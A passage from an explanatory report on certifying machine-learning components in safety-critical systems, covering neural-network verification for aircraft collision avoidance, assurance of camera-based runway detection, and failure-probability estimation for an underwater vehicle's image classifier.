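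A verifier is also a program and can have faults. Of more than 3,000 answers that α,β-CROWN gave in the main part of the competition, the organisers judged one incorrect. Two other verifiers gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, gave no such answers in 3,108. If those answers were independent trials, the zero-failure bound would support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 1,000. But the correct answer is usually unknown, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if someone has a counterexample. They hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

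### Properties, rounding and real encounters

A proof covers only the inputs specified in the property. Property 3 applies to distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a narrow range of angles, and high speeds. By volume, this region is about one part in 40 million of the full input range used in property 7. It is much more important than its volume suggests, since it contains head-on encounters at close range, but the proof does not cover the advisory at 1,900 feet. In 2026 the competition added 50 tests of monotonicity on these networks, which require an output to move in one direction as an input rises. Verifiers found violations in all 50, none of which had been revealed by the original ten properties. The organisers had not yet received a description of the tests, so it is unclear whether any of the violations matter for safety.

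Rounding leaves another gap, because many verifiers model a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the computer on an aircraft rounds at every step. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is lower. Ladner and colleagues checked each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and they warn that borderline cases could give different results in another. An engineer can reduce the problem by proving that the scores differ by more than the largest possible rounding error.

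The verifier's calculations can also go wrong. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected the calculation if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues note that this does not guarantee a correct answer. They found that property 2 held on one of 36 networks. The 2026 verifiers proved it on two of the same 36, so at least one of the 2017 counterexamples was probably spurious. Running the network on a proposed counterexample takes a fraction of a second and would usually expose such an error, but there is no equally simple check for a false proof.

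Proving that the aircraft will stay apart requires closed-loop verification, in which the verifier models how both aircraft move after each advisory. A correct proof about the network's advisory alone is not enough. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did this verification by working backwards from unsafe states to find encounters that lead to them. In part of one listed encounter, the distance falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet in 11 seconds while the advisory changes from weak right to strong right. During those seconds the system uses four of the 45 networks in turn, because the time to loss of vertical separation is decreasing and the previous advisory changes. None of the ten properties covers such a sequence. The backward search looks for any encounter that can go wrong, so its result is compatible with the good performance in simulations, which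 estimate how often that happens.

The inputs may also be wrong. Property 5 covers intruders between 250 and 400 feet away. If the intruder is at 350 feet but a faulty sensor reports 450, the network receives an input outside the region of the proof. An engineer could extend the region by the largest expected sensor error, but would need a reliable figure for that error.

### Guarantees for whole systems

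After reviewing 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, concluded that no method for certifying machine-learning software yet existed. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing verification and testing methods cannot provide the guarantee that such systems need. They define a classifier's probability of failure on demand as

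pfd = Σ (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × Op(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x and Op(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. A proof can make the first factor zero throughout a region. If proofs of correct output cover regions that receive 99.9% of real demands, the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. But the 99.9% comes from the operational profile, so someone has to estimate it from data. Some researchers also use robustness as evidence for a failure probability in each region.

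Bensalem and colleagues give three main reasons for their conclusion. Verifiers cannot handle large networks, or can handle them only when few inputs change. Tests that aim to activate as many units as possible do not reliably find more faults, because individual units have no clear meaning. The surroundings of a system such as a self-driving car are too uncertain for any proof made in advance to cover them. Competition results since 2023 have weakened the first reason, at least for some networks and small regions, but not the third. Littlewood proposed claiming that a simple backup device has no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly claim this of a network, because failures of networks are too easy to find.

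Their alternative has two steps. Engineers first analyse and simulate the whole system to find out which errors of the learned component would be dangerous and how often the system can tolerate them. They then analyse the component and try to show, with a stated confidence, that its error rate is below that limit. If the component's errors may coincide with failures elsewhere in the system, the engineers need a separate error estimate for each input, because an average error rate would not show this connection.

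The method proposed for the second step is a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system operates. Developers record past inputs, or the network's internal representations of them, and group similar ones into boxes. When a new input falls into a box, the monitor accepts the network's output if past outputs in that box were right and rejects it if they were wrong. The monitor can also warn when an input resembles nothing on record.

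The guarantee depends on how much data each box contains. If a box contains 300 independent past inputs, all with correct outputs, the zero-failure bound supports an error rate of at most 1% in that box. Developers must also estimate how often new inputs will fall outside all the boxes. A monitor that rejects every input would be safe but useless, so they must balance the error rate against the number of rejections. Bensalem and colleagues left for future work the formula that combines these estimates into one figure.

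## Landing by camera: certifying a network whose inputs are images

The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs, each a physical quantity that an engineer could set limits on. A camera image can have a million or more inputs, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Developers still want to land aircraft by camera, partly because a camera works without satellite signals or radio beacons at the airport. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe such a system and the evidence they would offer a regulator. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a US company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

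### From four corners to a position

A neural network receives each image and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners in it, along with a confidence score. The rest of the system is conventional software. One program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners, another tracks the corners from frame to frame, and a health monitor checks the results.

The position calculation uses the fact that a runway of known size looks smaller from further away. In a simple camera model, a runway W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears

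w = fW/d

pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a 30-metre runway is about 16 pixels wide at two nautical miles and 65 at half a mile. If the network gets the width wrong by one pixel, the distance calculated from the width alone is wrong by about 230 metres in the first case and 14 in the second. An accuracy figure in pixels therefore implies no particular position error unless it comes with a distance.

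### The data set in place of a specification

Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a runway or a pedestrian, but answers about runways are slightly easier to check. Surveyors know where the runway's corners are, so testers who know the camera's position and orientation can calculate where the corners should appear in an image and compare the network's answer. But they cannot state in terms of pixel values which images contain a runway, because the same runway produces quite different pixels in low sun, rain and snow, and a taxiway or a straight road may produce pixels similar to a runway's. The NASA researcher Goodloe notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a large data set is the only specification for perception tasks like this one.

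This breaks the chain of evidence that DO-178C requires, linking each requirement to particular lines of code and their tests. A network's weights come from its training data, so Durand and colleagues argue that the chain has to lead to the data. A formal proof can still cover robustness to small changes in pixel values, but they point out that such changes can represent sensor noise, not a change in brightness or scale.

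### Learning assurance for a runway detector

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, described it in 2020 as a W-shaped process. In the first half of the W, developers train a network and test it until it performs well enough. In the second half, they check the version that will run on the aircraft. Durand and colleagues follow a similar sequence.

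The developers first define the operating domain, the conditions in which the network will be used. This is the network's operational profile. For Xwing, whose cargo airline flew to 65 airports, the conditions included location, time of day, weather and the aircraft's roll angle. A hazard analysis then sets the required reliability. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative analysis, failing to detect the runway is a "major" failure, one step below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". It may happen on at most one approach in 10,000. The limit is this lenient because other systems check the network's output and the network never moves the controls directly.

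The next step is to show that the data cover the domain. Durand and colleagues divided theirs as follows:

| Purpose | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real images | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, synthetic images | – | 5,000 |
| Choosing among versions | 10 | 4,067 |
| Certification | 9 | 3,488 |

Durand and colleagues put all images from any one landing in either the training set or the certification set, because otherwise the network could score well by recognising near-copies of its training images. A separate team held the certification images, which the developers never saw. The training data deliberately included every runway the aircraft was expected to use, which Durand and colleagues call "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for an airline with fixed routes, but the test result doesn't indicate how the network would perform at any other airport.

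Coverage is hard to demonstrate even for known airports. If engineers divide each of five conditions into ten ranges, they get 100,000 combinations, nearly three times the number of images in the data set. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends deliberately collecting examples of rare and dangerous cases instead of gathering whatever data are available. Such a data set does not match the operational profile, so developers have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

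Durand and colleagues took a network that others had trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to find runways. They recorded the code, data and random seeds so that they could reproduce the result. But they consider only the finished network and the certification images essential for certification, because the regulator can judge the network by its performance, as it would a piece of hardware. EASA (2026) takes the opposite view in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Judging by performance alone would suffice if the test were large enough, but nine flights are too few, so evidence about training and data has to partly compensate for the small test.

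Some researchers also look for evidence inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes splitting a runway network's internal representation into simpler components. It proposes that developers of any such network should at least show that the network separates an image's content from its style, and that its predictions rely largely on the content. Durand and colleagues had dismissed this kind of analysis as unnecessary for certification and impractical for so many different designs.

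### A bound on the error for unseen images

EASA also expects evidence of generalisation, meaning that the network performs well on data it did not meet in training. A generalisation bound limits how much higher the true error rate may be than the observed one. One of the simplest follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability:

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

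Here n is the number of independent examples, M is the number of networks from which the developers chose using those examples, and 1 − δ is the confidence.

The bound is useless when applied to the training images. A network with 50 million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2^1,600,000,000 possible networks, so ln M is about 1.1 billion. With 23,442 images and 95% confidence, the square root is about 154, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. More refined bounds do better, but a separate test set is usually simpler and gives a tighter bound.

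If the 3,488 certification images count as independent, they give a margin of 2.1 percentage points for a network that the developers fixed before the test (M = 1). If the certification team tested 20 networks and picked the best, the margin would be 2.9 points. It would be wider still if the developers had adjusted each network in response to the previous score, so the certification team should limit how often it reports results.

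A margin of two percentage points is far too wide when the limit is one failure in 10,000. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take about 150 million images. The zero-failure bound needs only 30,000, but the network must make no errors on any of them. Both calculations depend on the operational profile. Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if the system operates mostly in conditions the data covered poorly.

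### The version on the aircraft

Developers usually have to convert a trained network before it can run on an aircraft's computer. The conversion may store the weights with fewer digits or merge some calculations, and either can change the output. Durand and colleagues therefore calculate the final performance figures on the converted network.

They estimated its failure probability in simulation. To keep the example simple, they varied only two conditions, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles. Their algorithm uses the results so far to predict where the network fails, then tries further conditions inside and around those regions, because the network works in most conditions drawn at random. It then weights each region by how likely its conditions are to occur in use. Dietterich reports that 57% of the algorithm's samples fell in failure regions,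 compared with 0.6% of random ones.

The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer could do after failing. One option is to use the network only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the limit. Another is to retrain it using only a general description of the failures, because training on the failed cases would make them invalid as a test.

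The units don't match, however, because the limit applies to a whole approach and the simulation draws one distance at a time. A real aircraft passes through every distance on its way down. A probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³ per image could mean that the network fails throughout one approach in 172 and never in the others, or that it misses about two images in every approach, since each certification flight supplied 388 on average. The tracker could probably bridge two missed images, but not the loss of a whole approach.

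The last step is to monitor the network in flight. The health monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the runway is the expected one, whether the corners fit together geometrically and whether the position has suddenly jumped. Operators also have to watch for gradual changes over months of use. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and drifting data.

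### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, writes that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Aircraft that land with no person in control belong to a further category, "advanced automation". EASA (2026) released draft guidance on that category in June and invited comments until 12 August.

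SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. The group wants authorities to accept compliance with the standard as a way of meeting their rules. The standard's supporting information is not due until mid-2027.

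In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It intends to start with low-risk uses, rely on existing safety requirements where they are adequate, and adopt industry standards where appropriate. It also wants separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, as the runway detector does, and "learning" AI, which continues to change. In the meantime, designers have to develop their own methods and coordinate them with the FAA, as Xwing was doing in 2023 with Durand and colleagues' work.

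*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but still different. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US research project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### From images to flight hours

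If the network made no errors on 3,488 independent certification images, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per image. But the images come from only nine flights. If each flight contained one approach and the network handled all nine correctly, the bound would be 28% per approach.

How much the extra images add depends on how strongly errors within an approach go together. Statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of independent images:

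n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same approach. With m at 388 and ρ at only 0.1, the 3,488 images are worth about 88 independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth 18. Recording the same approaches at a higher frame rate would add almost nothing.

Counting approaches is safer. The test also needs a definition of a failed approach, such as a position error above a stated limit for more than a stated number of seconds. To support a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 approaches at 95% confidence, the network would have to complete 30,000 approaches without a failure. That test is slow but possible, since Xwing's airline made more than 400 flights a week and cameras on all its aircraft could have recorded 30,000 approaches in about a year and a half.

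Aviation authorities usually set limits per flight hour, and the usual limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵. This requires

3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000

independent flight hours without a failure. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, that is also 300,000 approaches, or about 14 years of the airline's flights. On such flights, Durand and colleagues' limit of one in 10,000 approaches is ten times looser than the hourly one. If developers counted only the time in which the network is guiding the aircraft, the test would be longer still. At 100 knots the last four nautical miles take 2.4 minutes, so 300,000 hours of guidance would take 7.5 million approaches.

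Approaches are not fully independent either. Ten landings on the same runway on one foggy morning share the fog, the runway markings and the position of the sun. The developers would also have to go all 14 years without retraining the network.

### Calibrated confidence and conformal intervals

Designers who cannot show that errors are rare enough can try to make the network flag them, for example by using its own uncertainty. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Durand and colleagues discard detections that score below 0.7. If the scores are calibrated, about 30% of the detections that score just above 0.7 are wrong. A much higher threshold would let fewer errors through, but checking that a score of 0.9999 is calibrated takes tens of thousands of detections with that score, so designers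 again face the problem of testing for rare errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this kind of uncertainty to landing by camera.

Conformal prediction replaces the score with an interval that has a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. Suppose developers have n approaches that they did not use in training, with the true position known throughout. They note the largest position error in each approach and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For an error probability of α, they take the error at place

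k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

in the list and use it as the margin around every future estimate. With 99 approaches and α at 5%, k is 95. If the 95th error is 12 metres, then on at least 95% of new approaches the true position will stay within 12 metres of the estimate.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed. It requires only that the new approach be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order in which the approaches might have occurred is equally likely. Approaches drawn independently from one fixed distribution meet this condition. It fails if the recorded approaches were all flown in summer and the new one is in winter, or if the airport or camera has changed. Individual images don't meet it either, because images from the same approach resemble each other more than images from different approaches do.

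The formula also gives the amount of data a strict guarantee needs. Since k cannot exceed n, the smallest possible α is 1/(n + 1). Nine approaches can therefore support at most a 90% interval, and a 99.99% interval needs at least 9,999 approaches. This is fewer than the 30,000 for the zero-failure bound because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of approaches the developers might have recorded. With an unlucky set, the true coverage can be lower.

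The interval's 95% coverage is also an average over conditions. If 5% of approaches are in haze, the interval could contain the true position on 97% of clear approaches and only 57% of hazy ones and still have 95% coverage overall. A separate interval for haze would need its own set of recorded hazy approaches.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A second kind of warning comes from a detector that raises an alarm when a new image differs too much from the training data. Comparing raw pixels is of little use, because a small shift of the camera changes nearly all of them. Detectors therefore usually compare the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. Some measure the distance to the nearest training example, while others estimate how common such features were in training.

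The weakness of this method is that a network learns only the features that help with its training task, and those may not distinguish a new object from a familiar one. Dietterich describes a 2022 experiment in which he and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard set of small images, then showed it the other four. Training had moved the familiar classes away from the centre of the feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, but many landed among the familiar classes, where no detector using those features could pick them out.

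According to Dietterich, larger networks trained on much more varied data have considerably improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but no method can guarantee to detect them all. For a runway network, the dangerous case is an unfamiliar scene with familiar features, such as a taxiway with markings like a runway's. The network could mistake it for a runway with high confidence, and neither kind of warning would work.

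A geometric check can detect some of the remaining errors. Four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates' worth of information to test whether the corners are consistent. The test will often detect a single misplaced corner, but it may miss the error when the network fits all four corners to a parallel taxiway of similar proportions.

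### The monitor's own reliability

Whatever combination of checks the designers choose, the aircraft is in danger when the network is wrong and the monitor misses it:

P(undetected error) = P(network error) × P(monitor misses, given a network error)

Suppose the simulated figure is a rate per approach, so the network fails on 5.8 × 10⁻³ of approaches, or about one in 172. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁴, the monitor may miss at most 1.7% of those failures. By the zero-failure bound, the developers would have to see it catch about 174 network failures in a row. Collecting that many failures takes about 30,000 approaches, the same number needed to test the network and monitor together. Adding a monitor can therefore make the aircraft safer, but it does not shorten the test.

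Simulation can produce failures faster. If 57% of simulated cases are failures, about 300 runs would yield 174 of them. But the developers would have to weight these failures by how often they occur in use, and show that the monitor responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

The second factor in the formula is the fraction of the network's actual errors that the monitor misses, which can be much higher than the fraction it misses on a laboratory collection of strange images. A monitor that uses the same camera and internal features as the network is likely to fail on some of the same images, much as two pressure transmitters on the same pipe can both fail when it is blocked.

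False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it wrongly rejects 1% of images, each independently, 98% of approaches with 388 images will contain at least one false alarm. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the aircraft abandons the landing, but a real error then has more time to develop.

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing the position estimated from the camera's images with an independent one from satellite navigation or a radio landing system, because they can specify exactly how closely the two must agree. But this check may be unavailable when the camera is most needed. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the FAA and Daedalean flight-tested a neural-network landing system partly to find out whether it could serve as a backup when GPS fails. If GPS failed at an airport without a radio landing system, there would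 be no independent position to compare with the camera's estimate.

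## An underwater vehicle's image classifier: estimating failure region by region

An autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other structures may use an image classifier to recognise what is in front of its camera. Such vehicles are new, so there are few records of how often they fail. From 2020 to 2022 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded *SOLITUDE*, a project led from the University of Liverpool, to develop a safety argument for them. The researchers proposed to get more evidence from each recorded image by also testing the classifier on images that differ slightly from it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the first version of the method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021) improved it and connected it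 to the safety of a whole vehicle.

### A sum over cells

The method divides all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, the engineer estimates Op_i, the probability that the next input in use falls in the cell, and e_i, the share of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is then

pmi = Σ Op_i × e_i

This is the sum that Bensalem and colleagues later wrote for single inputs, with neighbouring inputs grouped together. Suppose there are only four cells:

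| Cell | Correct label | Share of use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pipe | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | Seabed | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| C | Valve | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| D | Pipe (half buried) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| All | | 1.00 | | 0.0061 |

The network misclassifies about one image in 164. Cell D contains 1% of the images but accounts for two-thirds of the errors. A random test of 100 images has a 37% chance of including none from D, and the error rate measured in such tests would average about a third of the true rate. The cell method needs only one recorded image from D to start, because the tester can generate thousands of similar images and measure D's error rate directly.

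The result still depends on how common D is. If half-buried pipes make up 2% of images instead of 1%, and cell A's share falls by one percentage point to compensate, the pmi rises to 0.0101.

### How often does each cell occur?

The values of Op_i are the operational profile in numerical form. The Liverpool group estimates them by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded image and averages the bumps:

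f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − x_j)

Here x_j is one of n recorded images and K is the shape of the bump. Op_i is approximately the density f at the centre of a cell multiplied by the cell's volume. The engineer has to choose the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps give almost no probability to scenes between the recorded ones, while wide bumps give too much to scenes that never occur.

Density estimation works well with two or three input values and badly with thousands. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and splitting each into just ten ranges would create 10³⁰⁷² cells. The group therefore uses a second model to compress each image into a short list of features, and estimates the density of those. Eight features with ten ranges each give 100 million cells. That is still too many to test, so the tester samples some of the cells and calculates a weighted average from them.

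### Adversarial examples and robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Researchers can find such alterations for most image classifiers, so a correct answer on a test image is weak evidence that the network will classify neighbouring images correctly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* reports that a network misclassified 42% of the images neighbouring one photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

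The proofs for the collision-avoidance networks treated robustness as a requirement that no input within a small distance changed the advisory. A single bad input nearby defeats such a proof, and it is also all an attacker needs. Reliability depends on what proportion of the nearby inputs are bad, because a vehicle that meets inputs at random will hardly ever encounter a bad one if they make up only a billionth of the cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that developers may waste their testing budget on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They suggest looking first for those that the system is likely to meet.

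To estimate e_i, a tester can draw random images from the cell and count the errors, but this is slow if the network misclassifies only one in a million. A faster technique, multilevel splitting, works in stages. The tester finds the 10% of images on which the network comes closest to a wrong answer, generates more images like those, and repeats. Because each stage keeps one image in ten, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million, and each stage needs only a moderate number of images.

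The tester also needs correct labels for images that no person has labelled. The group makes the cells smaller than the minimum distance between images with different labels, so all images in a cell should have the same correct label. If a cell contains a labelled image, the group gives its label to the images generated in that cell.

### The uncertainty of the estimate

Both factors are estimates, and if their errors are independent, the variance of their product is

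Var(Op × e) = e² Var(Op) + Op² Var(e) + Var(Op) Var(e)

Suppose the standard error in cell D is 0.003 for its share of use and 0.05 for its share of misclassified images. The standard error of the product is then 0.0013. If the uncertainty in the other cells is negligible, an upper limit of 1.96 standard errors above the estimate is

0.0061 + 1.96 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.0087

About 84% of the variance comes from the operational profile, so recording more missions would narrow the range, but testing more neighbours in D would hardly change it.

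To get the variance for the whole classifier, the engineer adds the variances of all the cells. This is valid only if the errors in different cells are independent too, which is doubtful because the same density estimate and compression model supply the values for every cell. If 10,000 equally uncertain cells had perfectly correlated errors, the total standard error would be 100 times larger than the calculation that assumes independence gives. A smaller problem is that the upper limits in the paper's benchmark results equal the mean plus 1.96 times a column labelled "variance", so that column seems to contain standard deviations.

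### Tests on vehicles

The project planned to demonstrate its safety argument on two real underwater vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon. The case studies in the journal version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning* (2022), used simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. The researchers show their failure estimates for both kinds of vehicle only as plots, with no failure probability stated in the text.

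These studies are much better evidence that engineers can carry out the calculation for a working vision system than that the answer is right. In a simulation the developers choose the lighting, the water and the route, so they don't have to find out how often each condition occurs in the sea. A stronger test would be to predict the error rate and then count the errors on a long series of real missions.

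### From misclassification to collision

An image error affects safety only if it leads the vehicle to do something dangerous. *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021) describes three analyses that connect image errors to dangerous actions. A hazard and operability study identifies what could go wrong, with causes and consequences. The engineers then describe the chain of events from each cause to its consequence, and combine the chains into a fault tree. The tree traces a top event, such as failing to keep a safe distance from the structure, down to basic events, including a misclassification, a wrongly placed box around an object and a hardware failure.

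Engineers can then work backwards from a tolerable probability at the top. Suppose the vehicle comes too close if its thruster fails, or if the classifier misses a pipe and the sonar misses it too. Suppose also that the classifier makes one decision per approach. If the limit is one in 1,000 approaches, the thruster fails on 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them and the sonar misses 10% of pipes, the classifier's error probability may be at most

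(10⁻³ − 2 × 10⁻⁴) / 0.1 = 0.008

The four-cell estimate of 0.0061 meets this requirement, but its upper limit of 0.0087 doesn't. A cautious assessor would reject the classifier or ask for more data. The calculation also assumes that the sonar and camera miss pipes independently, but a half-buried pipe may be hard for both to detect.

The group presents the result as an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. It extended templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The claim about the classifier rests on separate claims that the cells are suitable, the profile is accurate, the robustness estimates are sound and the weighted average is correct. An assessor can challenge any of these without repeating the whole analysis.

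The argument still lacked two parts in 2021. First, Zhao noted that no one had set a tolerable failure probability for the whole vehicle, and suggested that human divers' performance on similar tasks might provide one. Second, the cell method covers only misclassification. Wrongly placed boxes need a separate reliability model, because the error can be small or large and someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

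### Where the assumptions are weakest

Zhao acknowledges that it is hard to estimate a profile from sparse data in many dimensions, obtain an accurate test oracle, and choose how inputs vary within a cell. He adds that adversarial examples are rare and that cells are hard to sample without bias. He describes these as difficulties of assessing deep learning in general, which is fair, since an ordinary test set avoids some of them only by leaving the images between its examples untested.

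The assumption of one correct label per cell is reasonable for clearly different objects in raw images, but less secure after compression. A model that keeps only eight features may give a pipe and a straight ridge of sand almost the same values, putting them in the same cell. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, in which images of new classes landed among familiar ones, shows that this can happen with learned features.

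Cells without any labelled image are a more serious problem. The Liverpool group labels them by a majority vote of the network's own answers. Suppose a cell contains only images of a rusted valve, and the network classifies 98% of them as rock. The vote labels the cell "rock", so the estimated error rate is 2% when the true one is 98%. The method can detect inconsistent answers within such a cell, but not consistently wrong ones. Salay and Czarnecki were concerned about errors on inputs the training data did not represent, and those errors may well be consistent within a cell.

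How much this matters depends on how many future images will fall in cells that have no label. The Good–Turing formula, a standard result in statistics, estimates that share as

cells with exactly one recorded image / number of recorded images

When the cells are small and there are many dimensions, every image has a cell to itself and the ratio is 1. Nearly all future images would then fall in new cells. Larger cells or fewer features reduce the ratio but make it more likely that a cell contains two different objects. More recorded missions help with both problems.

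The result also depends on how inputs vary within a cell. Random changes to pixel values resemble camera sensor noise, but drifting sediment changes many pixels together and dims distant objects more than near ones. A network can be correct on 99.9% of randomly altered images and wrong whenever the water becomes cloudy, so the tester needs to model both the physical variation and the network.

### A certificate for a declared domain

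Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for regulators who need a pass or fail decision. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, within which the system must behave properly. A developer or an independent body then tests whether the system's failure rate within that range is below δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how much risk a society will accept. Settling the acceptable risk in public before the test is an improvement on leaving it to the developer.

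The test starts with an image that the network classifies correctly. A program called RoMA generates random variations of the image and records, for each, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. A second program, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither program needs access to the network's weights.

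The bell curve lets RoMA estimate a failure probability far below 1/n after trying only n variations. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the mean. But a sample of 1,000 rarely extends much beyond three, so checking that the sample fits the curve provides little evidence that the curve is accurate at six. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of dangerous errors, which could lead to an unsafe system being certified. They also report that scores from language models often fail the bell-curve check when the variations are typing errors. In one such case, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the exact value was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

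Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide the limit among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

Σ ω_i × P(failure in condition i) ≤ δ

where ω_i is how often condition i occurs. The sum has the same form as the Liverpool one, with three named conditions in place of the cells. They give no measured results. At 99% confidence, the number of images that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of δ is

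n = ln(100) / (2δ²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

for δ = 10⁻⁹. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion images without an error, which the computer could process in 77 minutes if anyone could collect so many independent ones. And δ is a limit per hour, while the programs estimate a probability per image. With ten images a second, and every error counted as a failure, the limit per image would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

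The estimate also leaves out errors on the original images, because it starts only from those the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of the original images and 0.1% of the variations of the rest. The certified failure rate would be near 0.1%, but the vehicle's actual rate would be about 2.1%. The developer would have to add the ordinary test error to the certified figure.

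Levy and Perl deliberately exclude inputs outside the declared domain and rely on a runtime monitor to detect them. If 1% of images fall outside and the network misclassifies half of those, they add 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, regardless of the error rate certified for the rest. The Liverpool method is meant to include such images, although for empty cells it has to use the network's own vote. Excluding them is more honest if the exclusion is prominent in the certificate and the developer can show that the monitor works. As with the runway detector, testing a monitor can take as much data as testing the network.

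Levy and Perl present sampling as necessary because exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, but the verification competition showed that this is no longer true of every network. Their better argument is that a verifier needs a model's weights, and a regulator often has no access to those of a commercial model.

### Performance by situation

Another approach is to use fewer, larger regions that people can name. In *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), the regions are driving situations, each a combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. The researchers, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, want to build a proven-in-use argument from a component running in shadow mode, where a computer records its answers but the vehicle does not act on them.

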